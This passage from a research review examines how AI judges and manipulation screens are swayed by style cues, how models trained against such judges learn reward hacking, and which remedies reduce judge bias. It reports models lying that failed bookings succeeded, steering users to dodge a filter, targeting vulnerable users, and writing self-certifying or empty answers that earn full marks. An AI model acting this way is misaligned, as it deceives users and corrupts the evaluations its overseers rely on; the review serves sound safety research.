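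A more promising approach is to fix the right answer in advance. Eshuijs and colleagues partly did this, since their labels depend on whether Gemma was instructed to manipulate, not on how people voted. But they then removed the four tactics that GPT-4.1 couldn't reliably recognize, and people also did poorly on those. If judges and people miss the same tactics, this filtering will remove the cases that would have shown it.

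Klem and Peters avoided the problem for one kind of sycophancy. They gave models the same quarrel from both sides and counted how often a model told both parties they weren't at fault. The two verdicts can't both be right, so the researchers could detect the inconsistency without a judge or human ratings. The principle is useful, though it is hard to see how to apply it to every form of manipulation.

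### The experiment that is missing

None of the studies discussed here varies polish and manipulation independently while asking the judge to look for manipulation. Eshuijs and colleagues varied manipulation, but this also changed the responses' style and quality. The studies that varied only style mostly had judges assess quality. These results therefore don't show how much polish helps a manipulative response get past a judge that is looking for manipulation.

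The experiment would need four versions of each response: honest and plain, honest and polished, manipulative and plain, and manipulative and polished. Researchers could establish the right answer without a vote by giving the writer a fact that the reader needs to make a good decision. The honest versions would give the fact its proper weight, and the manipulative versions would bury or slant it to push the reader toward a particular choice. The honest and manipulative versions should otherwise match in accuracy, completeness and length.

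Researchers would then add one kind of polish at a time, because the effects of different kinds could easily cancel out. Flattery might make a screen more likely to flag a response while technical vocabulary made it less likely, so adding both could produce no change.

An invented credential would make the honest response dishonest, so that version would need a real credential or an accurate citation of equal prominence. If the judge couldn't check the claim to authority in either version, the test would measure whether apparent authority makes it less attentive to the buried fact. A separate test could measure whether the judge recognizes invented authority as manipulation.

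The same judge should assess every version under two instructions, once for quality and once for manipulation. Comparing the results would show whether the manipulation instruction weakens a cue's effect, reverses it or leaves it unchanged. It would also be useful to add a condition in which the judge is told which tactic to look for, since judges in the flattery test of Eshuijs and colleagues were told this and judges in the manipulation test were not.

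For each cue, researchers should report d′ and c with and without the polish, counting a flag as "yes". On the skeptical view, flattery should lower c, making the screen more likely to flag, and no cue should reduce d′ much. On the shared-weakness view, an expert manner should reduce d′, because it hides manipulation without making honest responses look more innocent. The four versions also let researchers test the case in which only the manipulative writer adds polish, by comparing the polished manipulative responses with the plain honest ones.

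The sample would have to be larger than the 40 questions per tactic that Eshuijs and colleagues used. Suppose a screen flags 80% of plain manipulative responses and 10% of honest ones. If polish cut the share of manipulative responses flagged to 60%, d′ would drop by about 0.6, but with 40 responses of each version, the 95% margin of error on that change would be roughly ±1. With 400 of each, the margin would shrink to about ±0.3, and matching the versions question by question should narrow it further. Collecting graded scores would also avoid having to assume equal spread.

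People should rate the same four versions. If polish also lowered their d′, that would be evidence of a bias that comparing judges with human labels could not reveal.

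## What happens when a model is trained against the judge

During training, a model writes many thousands of responses, the judge scores them, and whatever scored well becomes more common. If a cue sways the judge, training will therefore reinforce it as long as it appears often enough by chance.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into three parts:

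score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term is all the extra credit a response earns from the judge's surface preferences. Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's score without raising the quality the score should measure. In the equation, average bias rises while average true quality stays flat or falls.

### How selection enlarges a small bias

An invented example shows how this can happen even when the bias is small. Ignore the noise, and suppose that quality and bias vary independently and follow normal curves. Among a model's responses to a question, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and bias has a standard deviation of 0.5. Selecting the responses with high scores then raises both, in proportion to their variances:

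bias's share of the gain = σ_B² / (σ_Q² + σ_B²)

In this example, that share is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of eight responses, it will on average be about 1.27 points above the mean in quality and 0.32 points above it in bias, so most of the gain in score comes from better quality.

As training continues, the model may learn most of what the judge rewards or reach the limit of its ability, so its responses become more alike in quality. Suppose the judge is as biased as before and the standard deviation of bias stays at 0.5, while that of quality shrinks to 0.2. Bias now supplies 0.25/0.29 of the gain, or 86%. The best-scoring of eight responses is only 0.11 points better than average in quality, but 0.66 points higher in bias.

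This is why small effects on single verdicts are only partly reassuring. Flattery barely moved scores in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, but even a small effect can matter in training when the real differences between a model's responses are also small. Confident wording similarly mattered most in near-ties.

The example is pessimistic in assuming that quality differences shrink. A model with plenty of room to improve could stay closer to the 20% case throughout training. The example also assumes that the cue continues to vary. Once a model uses a cue in every response, selection can't favor it any further, but the model has already learned to rely on it.

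### Training past a filter

Williams and colleagues ran an early direct test of using a screen during training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they trained the model to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

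In the booking conversations, the assistant's booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this and tended to give a low rating if the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. They tried four designs:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behavior
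- a list of principles modeled on Constitutional AI
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with removal above 2
- the general instruction again, but with the removed conversations reused as examples to avoid

Filtering often helped, but no design was clearly best, and combining the harm score with the reuse of removed conversations added little benefit. In the booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to raise doubts about whether the user should make the booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. This also let it avoid admitting the failure, and was harder for the filter to recognize as harmful.

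A filter could produce this change by removing more of the lies than of the steering. Suppose a model lies and steers users away equally often, and users reward both equally. If the filter removes 95% of the lies but only 30% of the steering, the remaining conversations contain 14 times as much steering as lying. Training then reinforces mostly steering, although no one intended to teach it.

In the conversations about personal problems and politics, GPT-4o-mini detected and removed much of the harmful behavior, but the model being trained could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. A filter can apparently classify most conversations correctly and still let through enough to teach a general habit.

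The harm could also be concentrated among a few people. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers about their personal problems, the model learned to identify those users and give them harmful answers, while behaving normally with everyone else. A random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of those users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change.

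These results show that training can produce harmful behavior that a judge fails to recognize, but not that a persuasive tone would get such behavior past the judge. Williams and colleagues asked the filter about harm, not manipulation, and didn't vary the wording of a response while keeping its content fixed. Steering someone away from a booking is a different action from lying about one, not a more convincing way to do the same thing. The reward also came from the simulated users, so once a response passed the filter, a more favorable judgment from the filter would not have raised the reward.

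How well the filters worked is also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini did the filtering and also made most of the measurements of harmful behavior. Any harm it systematically missed would have escaped both the filters and those measurements.

### Planting a known bias

More recent experiments study rubric-based training, in which a judge's score on a weighted rubric becomes the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the fixed principles of Constitutional AI and newer rubrics written for each prompt as versions of the same idea, and describes reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle rubric.

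Reward hacking is hard to study in an ordinary training run because nobody can observe true quality directly, and a real judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore planted one bias at a time. One judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second judge, running on the same model, added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a specific cue. The researchers could then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

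The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical questions from HealthBench and instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct. The cues were particular words, polite or reassuring closings, self-praise, and a rigid format. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were polite closings on VerInstruct and the rigid format on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely produced those cues there by chance.

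The table shows the HealthBench runs. The odds ratio compares how common the cue was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 training steps, before any hacking. A value below 1 means the cue was more common in unsuccessful responses.

| Planted cue | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 47.4 |
| Polite closings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
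| Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Rewarding self-praise left the model worse than before training, when it scored 42.8. On VerInstruct, hacking began at step 116 for particular words (odds ratio 1.09), step 301 for the rigid format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). In both datasets, the model took longer to exploit a cue that tended to appear in worse responses.

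The selection example can reproduce this pattern if quality and bias have a correlation of −0.5 instead of being independent. With a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 0.5 for bias, selecting high scores doesn't favor the cue at first, because the responses that contain it are worse by enough to cancel its bonus. Once the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.2, selection strongly favors the cue and slightly lowers quality. Such a bias could look harmless for hundreds of steps before becoming the main thing that training rewards. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the late and damaging appearance of self-praise fits this pattern well.

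Some of these changes were also hard to spot in a single response. The researchers gave another model the reasoning and answers from three responses at each of 16 points in training and asked it to look for reward hacking. It raised no alert in any of the three HealthBench runs in the table. A polite closing looks normal in one medical answer, so the problem is visible only across many answers, when nearly every one had started to include it. A manipulation screen that checks responses one at a time would have the same difficulty.

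An AI judge used to evaluate the trained model can be misled as well. After training on VerInstruct, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without a planted bias. But it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended questions graded by an AI judge (10.5 against 8.5). The researchers suspect that the hacking also misled that judge. The difference is small, though, and in the HealthBench runs self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score.

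The main weakness of the study is the size of the bonus. On what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, a bonus of 0.5 is far larger than most effects researchers have measured on single verdicts. The model discovered the cues in the same order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but even 0.3 is large. The study shows how training exploits a substantial bias, but gives little evidence about whether an ordinary judge's biases are large enough to cause the same trouble. It also measured true quality using another AI judge's scores, with whatever biases that judge already had.

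### Responses that certify themselves

A model can learn something like self-praise without a planted bonus. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models in two stages. In one version, they first trained a small model to imitate answers from a larger model that had been given the rubric and told to maximize the score. They then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-32B to judge its responses against the rubric.

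After a model had gone through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, a search for certain phrases flagged 3,082 of its 4,096 responses (75%) for claims that they were correct, complete or compliant with the rubric. One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model described the derivation it had supposedly given, declared that its response met the requirements, and received full marks.

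The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, this time telling it not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. The average score across all 4,096 responses fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing credit where the quotation was missing, or was only a heading or a request for an answer, lowered the average to 0.40.

Stricter grading would probably lower almost any response's score, so the empty claims may not account for all of this drop. The paper's comparison model doesn't settle this. Its average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search flagged just 1.7% of its responses, so regrading could have lowered the average by at most 0.017. Those flagged responses lost roughly 0.3 points each, compared with about 0.57 for the first model's. Still, the judge had to find supporting text for each criterion and often couldn't, which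 suggests that much of the lost credit was undeserved.

The collapse may not be typical of this training method either. GPT-4o-mini, also instructed to discount empty claims, scored models trained this way at 0.68 and 0.82 on held-out questions from the same science dataset. The size of the problem may therefore depend on the checkpoint or the grader.

The comparison model was trained against the same judge during reinforcement learning but rarely certified its own answers as compliant. Its first stage of training was different: it wrote its own answers while a larger model with access to the rubric guided its choice of each word. A weakness in the judge was therefore not enough to cause the behavior, because the model also had to produce the cue often enough for training to reinforce it. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the answers used for imitation may already have contained some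 claims of compliance.

Changing those answers didn't solve the problem. In a separate run, the researchers asked the larger model for complete answers without telling it to maximize the score. The trained model learned to write outlines that listed what an answer should discuss without discussing it. After 896 steps, a search for such outlines flagged 43% of its responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.68 to 0.36. The search also catches some legitimate step-by-step advice, but the judge had clearly been giving credit for content that wasn't there.

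Giving empty answers full marks can also prevent a model from recovering. In the run with self-certifying responses, all eight responses to a question received full rubric credit in 41% of cases. In those cases, the rubric score did not favor responses that contained an actual derivation. This resembles the late stage of the selection example, except that the judge's scores no longer reflect any difference in quality.

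For a manipulation screen, the equivalent would be a response that claims to be balanced while still steering the reader, similar to the false transparency that Eshuijs and colleagues dropped from their main test. None of these training studies used a manipulation screen's verdict as the reward, so it is unclear whether a model would learn to write such responses.

### Gains that other judges reject

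Defenders of AI judges can reply that many of these failures come from weak judges and poor rubrics, and that better ones would reduce or at least delay them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the responses against the same rubrics.

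Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, which makes the estimates conservative.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
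| New credits that were wrong, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. Overall, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. Larger student models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in wrong credits on medical questions.

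The rising percentages may exaggerate how fast the student was learning to exploit its judge. A criterion that switches from satisfied to unsatisfied and back counts as newly credited each time, so random changes make up more of the total once real progress slows. But a separate test on HealthBench supports the main conclusion. The student trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The student trained with GPT-OSS-120B had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended, though it might have peaked later in a longer run. The researchers trained only once in each configuration.

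When Mahmoud and colleagues classified these errors, they found 53,447 cases in which the judges gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for something the response implied but didn't state, or for content that was only loosely relevant. By their classification, the errors weren't mainly a matter of flattery or tone. GPT-OSS-120B made these types of mistakes in almost the same proportions as GPT-4o-mini, but much less often. The classification relied on the judges' written explanations, which might not reveal that a confident manner had made a judge less careful.

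The selection example suggests why a better judge may only delay the problem. If the standard deviation of bias falls from 0.5 to 0.25, bias accounts for 6% of the early gain instead of 20%. But once the standard deviation of quality has shrunk to 0.2, bias still accounts for 61% of the gain, compared with 86% for the more biased judge. With a better judge, the model has longer to improve in quality, and a developer who stops training in time could keep most of that benefit.

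### Where a better judge isn't enough

A judge that applies a rubric accurately can still reward the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model with the version trained under GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%.

The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness. They were also much longer and contained more incorrect claims. The rubrics were a likely cause, although the pattern resembles verbosity bias. About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact, disclaimer or formatting feature. Only about 9% went to checking that claims were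 correct or that unwanted content was absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Training with the stronger judge also led to a smaller drop in overall quality, which the panel assessed without a rubric. On medical questions, scores fell 2.26 points below the original model's after training with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 points after training with GPT-OSS-120B. On science questions, they fell 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. These scores still come from AI judges, and people might value the added detail more than the panel did.

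The case for better rubrics is plausible but has less direct support. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline. They also point out that listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. This is a particular problem for a manipulation screen, because its rubric would mostly list things to avoid.

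The regrading by Wang, Shi and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because better instructions made the same judge withhold a lot of credit it had previously given. But they applied those instructions to finished responses. A model trained against the stricter judge could adapt to it, perhaps by writing sentences that satisfy a requirement for quotations without answering the question.

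## Which remedies reduce the bias

Changing a judge's instructions takes almost no effort and can be done with any model, so it is usually the first remedy a developer tries. Other remedies change the judging procedure, correct the verdicts afterwards, edit the responses before they are judged, or alter the model's internal state. Most remedies help with some cues and some judges, and a few make the bias worse.

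### Instructions and procedure

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies across five judges released in 2024 and 2025. Four of the strategies are simple enough to use almost anywhere:

- Order swap: the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the result is a tie unless the two verdicts agree.
- Rubric: the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning along with its verdict.
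- Step-by-step: the judge writes out an analysis before deciding.
- Combined: the judge uses the rubric and the step-by-step analysis together, in both orders.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched human votes on 400 MT-Bench pairs, and the percentage that were correct on about 200 pairs from LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one response is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

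| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Step-by-step | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Step-by-step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

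The combined strategy helped three judges on MT-Bench, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points. Ties probably explain much of the difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while every judge except Claude called only 3% or 4% ties under the plain prompt. Swapping the order of the responses produces more ties, which brings those judges closer to the human votes. On LLMBar one response is always better, so every tie counts as an error. Extra ties may be acceptable to an operator who can send them to a person, but they are useless as training labels.

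Claude, by contrast, already declared ties in 24% of cases. The combined strategy halved that share and raised agreement by 11.5 points, so Claude's gain looks more like better judgment. Step-by-step analysis never lowered accuracy on either benchmark, and it needs only one call to the judge instead of two.

Soumik also tested the judges for bias, which agreement with people doesn't measure, using 50 pairs in which one response was a padded version of the other. The next table shows how often each judge chose the longer response minus how often it chose the shorter one, so 0 means no preference and +1 means it always chose the longer.

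| Judge | Plain | Step-by-step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Both strategies moved four of the five judges toward longer responses, though they mostly raised the judges' agreement with people. With 50 pairs, the margin of error on each figure could be as much as 0.28, so GPT-4o and Claude may have had no real preference under the plain prompt. The gap between Llama and Claude is too large to be explained by that margin.

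Formatting had a larger effect than length. Given the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold text, four judges preferred the formatted version by margins of 0.40 to 0.76. GPT-4o's margin was only 0.10. Step-by-step analysis lowered Claude's margin from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, so it helped, but most of the bias remained. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. The human figure is rough because one of the two readers was Soumik and they agreed with each other only about half the time.

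More detailed instructions may mainly make a judge stricter. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six pointwise judges with a detailed rubric and with a bare request for a score. The detailed prompt generally lowered scores, but the gap between clean answers and answers with an added cue stayed about the same. Most cues in this study lowered scores; irrelevant or incorrect references, for example, took GPT-4o's average from 9.12 to 3.94. That drop is hard to reconcile with how the researchers built the test, because they kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge had scored it around 9 or above. The size of the penalty may therefore depend on details of the set-up that comparing two prompts doesn't capture.

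### Correcting verdicts for length

If a judge's preference for length is stable, an operator can estimate it and subtract it. Dubois and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as the length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge compares models' answers to instructions. A simple version of such a correction fits a logistic regression to many verdicts:

ln[P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = q + φL

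Here q is the difference in quality between models A and B as the judge sees it, L is how much longer A's answer is, and φ is the judge's sensitivity to length. After estimating q and φ, the operator sets L to zero, which gives the win rate expected if the answers had been equally long:

corrected win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−q))

Suppose (with invented numbers) that model A wins 60% of its comparisons, its answers are always one unit longer, and φ is 0.5. The log-odds of a win are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Subtracting 0.5 for length leaves −0.09, a win rate of about 48%, so model A was ahead only because its answers were longer.

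Soumik's figures show why the correction must be specific to the judge. If neither judge ever declared ties, Llama's preference of +0.44 would mean choosing the longer response 72% of the time, or log-odds of 0.94. Claude's −0.12 would mean choosing it 44% of the time, or log-odds of −0.24. An operator who applied Llama's correction to Claude would subtract 0.94 from −0.24. The longer of two equally good responses would then win only 23% of the time, a much larger bias than Claude had before the correction. The correction should also be specific to the prompt, since GPT-4o went from roughly neutral to +0.26 when it reasoned step by step.

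Longer answers can also be better. Soumik had the judges compare 25 full answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, and they correctly preferred the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. A regression fitted to ordinary data, where longer answers are often more complete, can count some of this justified preference as bias and penalize thoroughness. Estimating φ on pairs with equal content avoids the problem if the padding in those pairs resembles the padding that models produce.

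Length is unusually easy to correct for because a program can count words. There is no similar measure of a calm, expert manner, though an operator could ask another model to rate it and add the rating to the regression. The correction would then inherit that model's errors. A model trained on length-corrected scores is also still rewarded for every cue the regression leaves out.

### Rewriting responses in a neutral style

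An operator can try to remove a cue instead of correcting for it. Soumik recommends standardizing the formatting of responses before a judge compares them. This is fairly safe because a program can strip out headings and bold text without changing the words, though a complicated technical answer may become harder to follow.

Neutralizing tone is riskier because another language model has to rewrite the response in plain wording before the judge reads it. If this works, the judge no longer sees the confidence of a wrong answer or the hesitation of a correct one. But the rewriting model may drop a detail, repair a bad argument or turn "probably" into a flat assertion. It may also be swayed in the same way as the judge and repeat a doubtful claim of expertise as fact.

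Xu and colleagues tried to undo the effect of three unfavorable cues in two ways, by removing the cue from the text and by changing the judge's internal state directly. Both shifted scores, but changing the internal state had a clearly larger effect.

The main problem with using neutral restatements to screen for manipulation is that tone can be the manipulation. Three of the nine tactics that Eshuijs and colleagues kept in their tests apply emotional pressure, for example through artificial deadlines. If a response frightens its reader into buying insurance today, a neutral restatement might include only that the insurance is available and that the reader should consider it. The judge would correctly find nothing wrong with the restatement, but the reader would see the original. Cherry-picked evidence and strategic omission should mostly survive the rewriting and might even be easier to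 notice without the polish.

A screen could therefore judge both versions and flag a response if either one looks manipulative, though this would raise more false alarms. If judging each version wrongly flags 10% of honest responses, judging both wrongly flags between 10% and 20%, depending on how much the errors overlap. The difference between the two scores also estimates how far the wording moved the judge on that response. An operator could send responses with a large difference to a person, without first deciding whether the tone was a trick or just good writing.

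### Collecting evidence before the verdict

Another approach leaves the response alone but limits what the judge can use when it decides. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a procedure that they call Proof-Before-Preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each response's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support them. It gives no verdict yet.
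2. The notes are now fixed, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes.
3. The scores add up to a ranking, and the judge's explanation has to refer to the notes.

Fixed notes are meant to stop the judge from forming an impression first and finding reasons for it later. In one test, five small open-weight judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries with the same content. One summary was then padded or made more assertive. Under an ordinary prompt, either change raised that summary's share of wins by 4 to 11 percentage points. With fixed notes, the share rose by no more than 2 points.

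A prompt that listed the same four criteria but didn't fix the notes did worse than the ordinary prompt, with increases of 8 to 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earned extra credit on criteria such as fluency. A rubric can apparently give a judge more chances to reward a surface cue, which may also be why Soumik's longer prompts increased the preference for length.

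The result for fixed notes is promising but hard to interpret, because the judges also declared far more ties. Before the researchers added any cue, the judges called 82% to 94% of the equal pairs ties under this procedure, and almost none under the ordinary prompt. Ties are the right answer for equal summaries, but a judge that called everything a tie would also appear immune to padding and confident wording. The main experiments don't show how often the procedure misses a real difference. The study also lacks confidence intervals and doesn't measure the cost of the additional steps.

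A judge screening for manipulation could similarly start by listing the response's claims, the support for each and any calls to action. This should work well for invented surveys and false deadlines, which the judge can quote, but less well for omissions. The honest alternative that Eshuijs and colleagues supplied seems better suited to omissions because it contains the missing material.

### Judges that reason at greater length

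Earlier results are mixed for asking an ordinary model to think step by step, which is different from using a model trained to reason. It helped Soumik's judges choose correctly, but it tended to make the judges in Hwang and colleagues' experiments more susceptible to persuasion.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested trained reasoning with three small Qwen 3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning phase. It used RewardBench, a benchmark with four categories of paired responses. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. The averages are simple means of the four categories.

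| Method | Average accuracy | Safety | Compute relative to plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79.1% | 84.2% | 1× |
| Combining repeated runs | 80.0% | 84.5% | 3× |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 91.7% | 8.2× |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 95.3% | About 1.3× |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 87.7% | 1.8× |

Reasoning gave the largest overall gain for a moderate amount of extra compute. On safety, though, a rubric did much better, including for the 1.7-billion-parameter model (84.5% with a rubric and 71.7% with reasoning). Jayarao and colleagues think this is because judging safety means applying a policy, and their rubric spelled out what counted as a proper refusal and which subtle failures to penalize. Screening for manipulation also means applying a policy, so a good rubric may help more there than reasoning. The rubric didn't help the smallest model, which did worse than chance on safety either way.

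The study also reports that reasoning makes judges less susceptible to surface cues. A false claim that 90% of people preferred one response changed 13.4% of the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts without reasoning and 8.2% with it.

However, the researchers also tested an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter as a control. It changed 10.8% of verdicts without reasoning and 6.2% with it. The claim about popularity exceeded those rates by only 2.6 percentage points without reasoning and 2.0 with it, so reasoning narrowed the gap only slightly. The same was true of length. In the two categories where the researchers padded the worse response, padding exceeded the control by about 10 points without reasoning and about 9 with it.

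Reasoning seems to have made the judge steadier overall, which is valuable, but not much better at ignoring persuasive cues. These were very small models, and a larger reasoning judge could behave differently.

### Judges that can check the work

A judge with tools can run code, query a database or open files instead of relying on a response's claims. In the earlier model of confident wording, this should increase g, the judge's sense of which answer is factually better, until a bonus for tone no longer matters.

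*Grounded but Not Immune* tests whether it does. Four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, assessed whether an AI agent had completed its task. Each judge assessed every case three times with no cue, then three more times with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's majority verdict. Automatic checks determined the right answers.

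The false expert opinion overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. Judges seemed to resist it better on work that came with executable tests than on work on files, although the researchers didn't measure how easy each type was to verify. Even a hedged remark from someone who said they had only skimmed the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

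In most of the Claude judges' failures (67% for Sonnet and 75% for Opus), the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the expert. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. A panel of three language models, including Opus 4.7 itself, made these classifications, so the percentages are approximate. The Claude judges also deferred more often when they investigated longer, but difficult cases probably lead to both, so this doesn't show that investigation causes deference.

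Deferring to an expert can be sensible when the evidence is ambiguous, but it is much harder to justify when the judge has just confirmed the facts itself.

The researchers tried four remedies with Sonnet 4.6. A flip is harmful when the expert's opinion changes a correct verdict to a wrong one, and helpful when it does the reverse.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
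| Instruction to distrust earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction prevented the most harm, but it also removed more than half of the benefit. It prevents errors in 13% of the cases the judge initially gets right and prevents corrections in 18% of the cases it initially gets wrong, so it improves accuracy if the judge starts out right more than about 58% of the time. That should be true of most judges anyone would want to use. But the researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of cue the judge would face, so it would probably work less well against an unfamiliar one.

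Two other findings suggest remedies that cost nothing. Telling the judge in a note that there was a particular error swayed it far more than asking it to check for that error, so operators should pass on earlier reviews as questions to investigate. The expert's opinion also had about half as much effect when it appeared in the middle of the agent's work as when it appeared in the judge's own instructions. Claims in a manipulative response appear only in the agent's work, where they have less effect, unless someone copies them into the judge's prompt.

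### Panels and debate

Using several judges averages out their random errors but leaves the average of their biases. In Soumik's figures for the plain prompt, the five judges' preferences for length average +0.18, much less than Llama's +0.44, because Claude and GPT-4o prefer shorter responses. Their preferences for formatting average +0.53, because all five favor it. Mixing models from different developers therefore reduces the length bias but can't remove a preference that they share.

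Majority voting can make a shared preference stronger. If three judges vote independently and each chooses the formatted response 80% of the time when the content is equal, the formatted response wins the majority vote about 90% of the time. In a review of earlier work, Soumik reports that Verga and colleagues (2024) found that diverse panels improved reliability, while Ma and colleagues (2025) found that adding perspectives can amplify some biases. Averaging graded scores avoids the amplification from voting but leaves the original bias in place.

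Running one model several times is easier than assembling a panel of different models, but it helps little. When Jayarao and colleagues combined repeated runs, average accuracy rose by less than a point for three times the compute. The runs differ only by chance, so they have the same biases.

In a debate, one model argues that a response is manipulative, another argues that it isn't, and the judge decides after reading both. This is meant to give the judge new information as well as another opinion. The model arguing against the response can point out that a cited survey doesn't exist or that the response left out an obvious drawback, which a judge working alone might miss. Debate could also neutralize the effect of tone. If both sides argue with equal confidence, each gets the same bonus b in the earlier model, the bonuses cancel, and the verdict depends on g.

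Debate reduces the bias only if the debaters are evenly matched. A more persuasive debater on the wrong side would bring the bias back, and the adaptive persuader in *Jagged Judges* changed many verdicts, more often away from the correct label than toward it. The judge should probably also read both cases together, with neither side getting the last word, because in Kim and Khashabi's tests rebuttals swayed most models more than side-by-side arguments did.

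Debate can also harm honest writers. A model assigned to argue that a response is manipulative will try to make that case against every response, including good ones. If the judge gives some weight to every accusation, its threshold for flagging falls, and it will catch more manipulation partly because it flags more responses of every kind, honest ones included. A test of whether debate improves a screen should therefore report sensitivity (d′) and the flagging threshold (c) separately.

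### Reading the judge's explanations

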